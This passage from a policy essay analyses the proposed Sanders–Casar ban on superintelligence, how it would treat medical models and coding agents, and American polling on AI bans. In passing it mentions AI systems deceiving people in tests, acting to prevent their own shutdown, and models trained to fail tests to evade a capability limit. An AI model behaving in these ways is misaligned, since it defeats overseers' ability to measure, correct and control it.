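Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compared these terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the September 3 summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves the company. The new department would oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The government would seek international agreements to extend the ban abroad.

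The summary contains no exemption for medicine. Special-purpose medical systems would stay legal if they have none of the precursor traits, because they are too narrow to be superintelligent and usually too small to fall under the pause. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, contrary to a post about the announcement with more than 300,000 views, which claimed that all AI development in the United States would stop. He also said he was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". A mammogram reader or AlphaFold could indeed continue, but it's much less clear whether the general models that now plan experiments and run specialist tools could.

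### Whether the bill would outlaw today's models

Schlangen argues that the leading AI systems already have the forbidden traits. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their press material for the introduced bill that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. He allows that people could dispute whether METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that simply automate it.

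Company figures support him. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

A company could still argue in its defence that a model doing a quarter of the work hasn't automated research, because the bill refers to the "process" of research. It could cite the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that delegating tasks to AI differs from automating them, and that automating tasks differs from automating the whole process of research. People still choose the problems, and between tasks they do work that nobody can specify in advance. This defence would get weaker as the model's share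 of the work rose, and it wouldn't apply to the hacking trait.

If Schlangen's reading is correct, the bill would also leave the department few AI systems to charter. The pause and the charters assume that some very large systems will eventually be legal. But most such systems can write software, many can find security flaws or deceive people in tests, and on that reading the bill would make it illegal to possess a system with any of these abilities.

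The sponsors may expect developers to remove the offending traits, since one of the department's jobs is to supervise their removal. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing knowledge after training is unreliable, but a company could perhaps train a large scientific model without hacking manuals in its training data. It would be harder to make one that couldn't help with AI research but could still write the programs it needs to analyse an experiment.

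Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. This objection is less persuasive, because governments restrict explosives and smallpox samples before anyone gets hurt, and punishment after the fact would be useless if a system killed everybody.

He has a better point about the scope of the criminal penalties, which cover recklessness as well as intent. In American law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it without good reason. A university laboratory that downloaded an open model for coding, knowing that it might speed up AI research, could have trouble showing that it wasn't reckless. Limiting the offence to large developers would protect such laboratories without reducing safety much.

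The list fixes one weakness of a ban based on breadth alone, because it also covers narrow systems that help design weapons. But it might make the drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents illegal even for a company using it to look for Alzheimer's treatments. A court might decide that the software is harmless under this law, since a program for designing molecules could hardly lead to superintelligence, or it might apply the list literally. That uncertainty could discourage a company from developing a medicine nearly as much as a ban would.

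### A permanent ban or a high bar

Some supporters of AI regulation oppose the bill because it is permanent. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. But he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also considers the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and worries that authoritarian governments could exploit the rules.

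Marcus wrote on September 3, so he was responding to the announcement, not the introduced bill. The bill's higher threshold makes the ban somewhat narrower, and the sponsors also want other countries to adopt it. Marcus's point about measurement still applies. If a regulator used 100 tests, beating people on 51 of them instead of 50 would make a system illegal, and a developer could stay under the limit by training its model to fail a few.

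He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that permits, without special approval, both narrowly scoped AI tools and systems that developers can reasonably expect to be significantly below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build systems with "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

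The proposals differ in practice once somebody solves the safety problem. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the ban would stay in place unless Congress voted to change the law. Under Aguirre's wording, a company could go ahead if it met the standard, so it would have a commercial reason to fund safety research. Marcus likes this incentive, but the company would also have a reason to press the authority to interpret "high assurance" generously. Aguirre's wording has no separate requirement for public support.

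Not everyone who endorsed the bill seems to want a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation of technology, would object to the bill's precautionary approach as well as its length. In ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue that most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and add safeguards as needs appear. In their view, requiring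 developers to prove safety first deprives people of benefits that nobody sees, such as a treatment that a company decided not to pursue.

That's a strong argument for leaving special-purpose medical AI alone, and it counts against the vaguer parts of the precursor list. It's much weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because Castro and McLaughlin's reasoning depends on most risks being reversible, and opponents of superintelligence fear a disaster that nobody could reverse. Someone who thinks control is likely to work can still prefer ITIF's approach, but then the disagreement is about the size of the risk, not how to treat innovation in general.

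### Yudkowsky's exception for biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the strictest version in a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. If he could write the laws freely, he said, he might allow one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers couldn't train them on internet text, or "to the level where they start talking or planning". He said he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

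His exception restricts a system's training data as well as its capabilities. An inspector can check whether the data includes web pages much more easily than whether a model has become superintelligent. It would also be hard for a model trained only on protein data to learn persuasion or hacking. For these reasons, his exception draws the clearest line anyone has proposed between a medical tool and a general system.

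Yudkowsky's exception would also give up more of AI's benefits than the other proposals would. Much of what researchers know about disease is in written papers, and his wording would probably exclude a model trained on them, even if the developer bought clean copies from publishers. His ban on planning would rule out an AI that chooses its own experiments. The exception would still allow some of the biological tools rated most dangerous in RAND's assessment, because they fit his description of narrow systems that don't talk.

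### Three systems under each rule

The table applies the five rules to AlphaFold 2, to a general model sold for drug discovery (such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind), and to a coding agent that an AI laboratory uses for its own research.

| Rule | Protein-structure model | General model for drug discovery | Coding agent for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Legal | Legal unless it is superintelligent | Legal unless it is superintelligent |
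| Treaty draft | Legal, though larger protein models need an exception | New versions probably need an exception | Training probably exceeds the cap, and the research itself is restricted |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Legal if it has no precursor trait | Probably paused, then needs a charter; banned if it has a precursor trait | Probably banned |
| Aguirre's wording | Legal | Legal if well below the frontier; otherwise developers must show it is safe | The same, unless it passes as a narrow tool |
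| Yudkowsky's exception | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |

All five rules allow the protein model. Supporters of a ban can therefore promise to keep AlphaFold, and a competent drafter could write that promise into law. ESM3 shows that drafters would need to set any computing limit carefully, but the Sanders–Casar threshold allows a protein model trained with about nine times as much computing as ESM3.

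The drug-discovery model, GPT-Rosalind, is harder to classify because it is a general model labeled for a particular group of customers. If "medical AI" were exempt, any AI laboratory could train its best general model on some extra chemistry and claim the exemption. A regulator would have to examine what else the model could do. The treaty's technical body and Aguirre's independent authority could both do that, but it would be difficult to do through a fixed rule in a statute.

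A strict line between tools and superintelligence would slow some medical research. Claude's protein-design work and Mithril Medicine's coordination of outside laboratories both used general models. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, developers of such models would have to wait for the new department, and if Schlangen is right about the precursor traits, they could wait in vain. The medical breakthroughs Casar refers to would then have to come mainly from specialist models and the people who run them, which is possible but slower.

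The Statement on Superintelligence would not cover a coding agent until the agent became superintelligent, though a company may use one to build superintelligence. Aguirre names software development as one of three abilities to watch, which suggests that he wants his proposal to cover coding agents. But he permits narrow tools as a separate group, and a company could argue that a system that only writes code is narrow, however good it is. He could close that gap by requiring narrow tools to stay below the frontier in those three abilities.

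Sanders and Casar's bill has the opposite problem. It would ban systems that have a certain capability, so the same agent would be illegal even at a hospital that used it to fix a booking system. The treaty draft handles this case better because it restricts the research, whether a person or an AI does it. To enforce that, inspectors would need access to the companies but not to the hospital.

### The bill's prospects and a narrower plan

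Congress hasn't passed the bill, which Cappelletti thought was unlikely to pass when the sponsors introduced it. Republicans controlled both houses and hadn't agreed even on much milder rules. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

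Casar already has a smaller bill in mind. On November 6, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. He wanted the ban to last until people had better control of the situation, so it sounds more conditional than the permanent ban he introduced in September.

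When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. As Schlangen notes, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once, without defining it, so the narrower bill would need new wording.

Narayanan thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could end human control, though he doubts that Anthropic's figures show an intelligence explosion is close. He considers that loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than superintelligence itself or a computing threshold. Under a rule against it, a laboratory could use coding agents as long as people understood the work and made the main decisions about what to train next. A hospital's coding agent and any medical model would also be legal.

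A company could satisfy a ban on closed loops on paper by having someone approve a long list of decisions every morning, much as Gwern fears drone operators already do. The ban might also apply too late. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people were still running its research, which the ban would have allowed. Lawmakers worried about the speed of progress would need a second rule and inspectors who could measure that speed.

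## What surveys show about bans and medical AI

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that should not be lifted without strong public support. The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside it to show that this support is missing. In the press release, Hardin reports that 64% of Americans think superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% support the status quo. But the 64% combines people who would refuse superintelligence at any date with people who would not.

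### How many people chose "never"

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the full results, including the definitions respondents read. "Superhuman AI" meant superintelligence in the usual sense. "Expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks.

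The table also includes figures from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which splits the 64% into its two parts. The figures marked "about" come from subtraction.

| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
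|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the pollsters call "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Not sure | about 4% | about 4% |

30% of Americans reject superintelligence regardless of timing, and slightly more than half of the 64% would accept it if it met the safety condition. The 30% may slightly overstate settled opposition, because people who think superintelligence can't be controlled and people who just dislike the idea would both choose "never", and the first group might reconsider if researchers found a way to control it.

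The 5% figure covers only people who want development "as quickly as possible". Another 11% or so would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, and they are also fairly happy with the status quo. In Hardin's press release, Max Tegmark says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes this 11% and everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. It would be fairer to say that about 16% support development under present conditions, which is still a small minority.

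People gave different answers when they could approve of several policies at once. In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. Those views are consistent if people want slow development after the pause, but some were probably agreeing with anything that sounded careful. However, 39% of daily AI users supported unrestricted development.

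Among respondents who scored well on a quiz about current AI, 72% opposed building superhuman AI for now, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. The institute concludes that people who know more want more caution. But the quiz covered whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who believed worrying things about AI tended to score higher. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to development, though they may have overrated themselves.

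Two-thirds of respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed, and only 23% thought something would prevent it. At least 31% must therefore oppose building it under present conditions but expect somebody to build it anyway. This fits O'Sullivan's complaint that people have come to treat it as inevitable.

### Cures as a reason to build

The poll also found that 83% of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but only 58% said the same about superhuman AI "ending disease, aging, and death". A campaigner could take this to mean that people want cures from weaker systems and don't want superintelligence to go further.

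The wording may explain much of the gap, though. Ending death is a much stranger promise than curing diseases, and many people may not want it from anyone. Among the respondents who did best on the quiz, 91% approved of the first reason and 55% of the second.

A bigger problem with citing the 83% as support for special-purpose tools is that expert-level AI isn't one. Respondents had read that it would pursue complex goals independently, run research projects without human guidance and manage corporate strategy, as well as treat patients. The poll compares something like AGI with superintelligence and has no question about systems like AlphaFold.

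Another result suggests that some respondents misunderstood the questions. Two-thirds said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the 23% may think extinction is too unlikely to worry about, but others may have meant only that extinction is bad.

### What people want from AI in medicine

Polls about medicine show more support for AI. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found them more open to AI for heavy data analysis than for personal matters. Sixty-six percent thought AI should have a role in developing new medicines, while 73% thought it should have none in advising people about their faith.

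They are less comfortable with AI in their own treatment. A year later, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care and 53% felt they had little or no control over it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*. Nearly half weren't sure whether anyone had used AI in their care.

Two polls show a similar contrast. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), a computer scientist at the university said that most people saw promise in medical innovation, but the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found Americans divided about AI's effect on health care. Opinion may have become less favorable between the two polls, but people can also welcome a new drug while worrying about a hospital replacing its nurses with software.

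Many people also doubt the motives of the companies that promise cures. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, but 78% thought they were trying to replace workers, and the same share thought they were trying to gain power for themselves.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) has probably come closest to asking whether benefits can justify building AI, in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. About half (49.5%) disagreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6% thought that not creating it would be irresponsible. These questions were about AI in general, and someone could easily think it irresponsible to do without AI that reads mammograms and still want nobody to build a superintelligence.

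None of these pollsters made people choose between narrow medical tools and superintelligence, or told them what they might give up by choosing. It would be better to tell respondents that refusing superintelligence might delay some cures by, say, ten years, and then ask whether they would accept the delay. If pollsters don't mention a delay, respondents can favour both caution and cures.

### How the choice of answers changes the result

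Support for stopping AI depends heavily on which other options a survey offers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Those were the only two options, so a person who wants a permanent ban and a person who wants a few more safety tests would both have had to choose "careful".

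The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults in September 2026 to choose among four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it that month, along with optimism about scientific advances. Quinnipiac's 30% gave quite a different answer from the 30% who chose "never" a year earlier, because they would let development resume after an evaluation, and "powerful AI" covers much more than superintelligence.

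In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal, and 68% supported it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Because the proposal combines a ban with a pause, the result doesn't show how many people want the ban to be permanent. The institute's 30% suggests that far fewer than 68% do.

Bryson Gillette also polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The difference from the 64% opposed a year earlier doesn't show that opposition fell, because the earlier poll covered all adults and offered a conditional answer, while this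 one was about companies, and some voters might prefer a government project.

Small changes in wording can also affect survey results. In a 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls. It thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that question wording couldn't explain the general gloom about AI. When Pew offered a middle answer in June 2026, 37% chose it, but 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good and 34% said it would do more good than harm. Wording changed the size of the negative group, and sometimes whether it was a majority, but it was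 larger than the positive group in every survey.

Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random, and left out panels that anyone can join. He cites a poll of one such panel, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Bryson Gillette says it selected respondents at random, but selecting at random from a panel helps only if the panel resembles the country.

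Sponsors deserve some suspicion too, because they choose the questions and write the headlines. The Future of Life Institute's press release left out the split between "never" and "not yet". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, but this is weak evidence about options the poll left out. Pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI also find a cautious public, however. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

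The opinions may also be less firm than they appear from the percentages. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people say they aren't sure when asked some questions about AI. In the institute's poll, only about 4% were unsure what to do about superhuman AI, although many had presumably just read their first definition of it.

### AI researchers and other countries

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, rather than whether anyone should build it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress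 would be better for humanity.

Those forecasts are now old, and a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction might want a ban, a delay or just a bigger safety budget. In the institute's poll, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group listed, but heavy regulation was the approach they supported most. A sample of 2,000 ordinary adults can't include many such workers, so neither result is precise.

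Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI compared with people in other countries. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant (2026), *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup also found more fear for the future in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault (2026), *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* reviews mainly American and British opinion and warns against generalising from it.

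Gallup's result doesn't show that the rest of the world wants superintelligence. A farmer who likes an app that identifies crop diseases has good reason to feel positive about AI but may never have thought about machines that outperform all of humanity.

### Whether a poll can count as consent

The polls support part of the consent argument. Most Americans polled about superhuman AI didn't accept it under present conditions, which is good evidence that consent is missing in the United States. It would be much harder to show by polling that people had consented, especially by Häggström's standard of a worldwide majority, because no poll on the question has covered the whole world.

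Opinion can also change quickly. Zhang (2019) found that Americans had mixed views on developing high-level machine intelligence. In Pew's surveys, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. If a few good years and a new cancer drug reversed that trend, the Statement's condition of public support might be met even though the risk hadn't changed. Because the decision would be irreversible, it should rest on more than one favourable survey.

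American voters will support strict safety rules and probably a conditional pause, but a permanent ban is riskier for politicians to campaign on. The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. Pew found 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI, while YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious.

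Whether narrow tools are enough depends on what they can do, so public opinion can't settle the question. The two-thirds of Americans who want AI to help develop medicines might have been thinking of AlphaFold, a chatbot, or a general model like Claude running protein-design programs. Even if every voter wanted only narrow tools, researchers would still have to find out whether those tools could do the planning that Claude now does.
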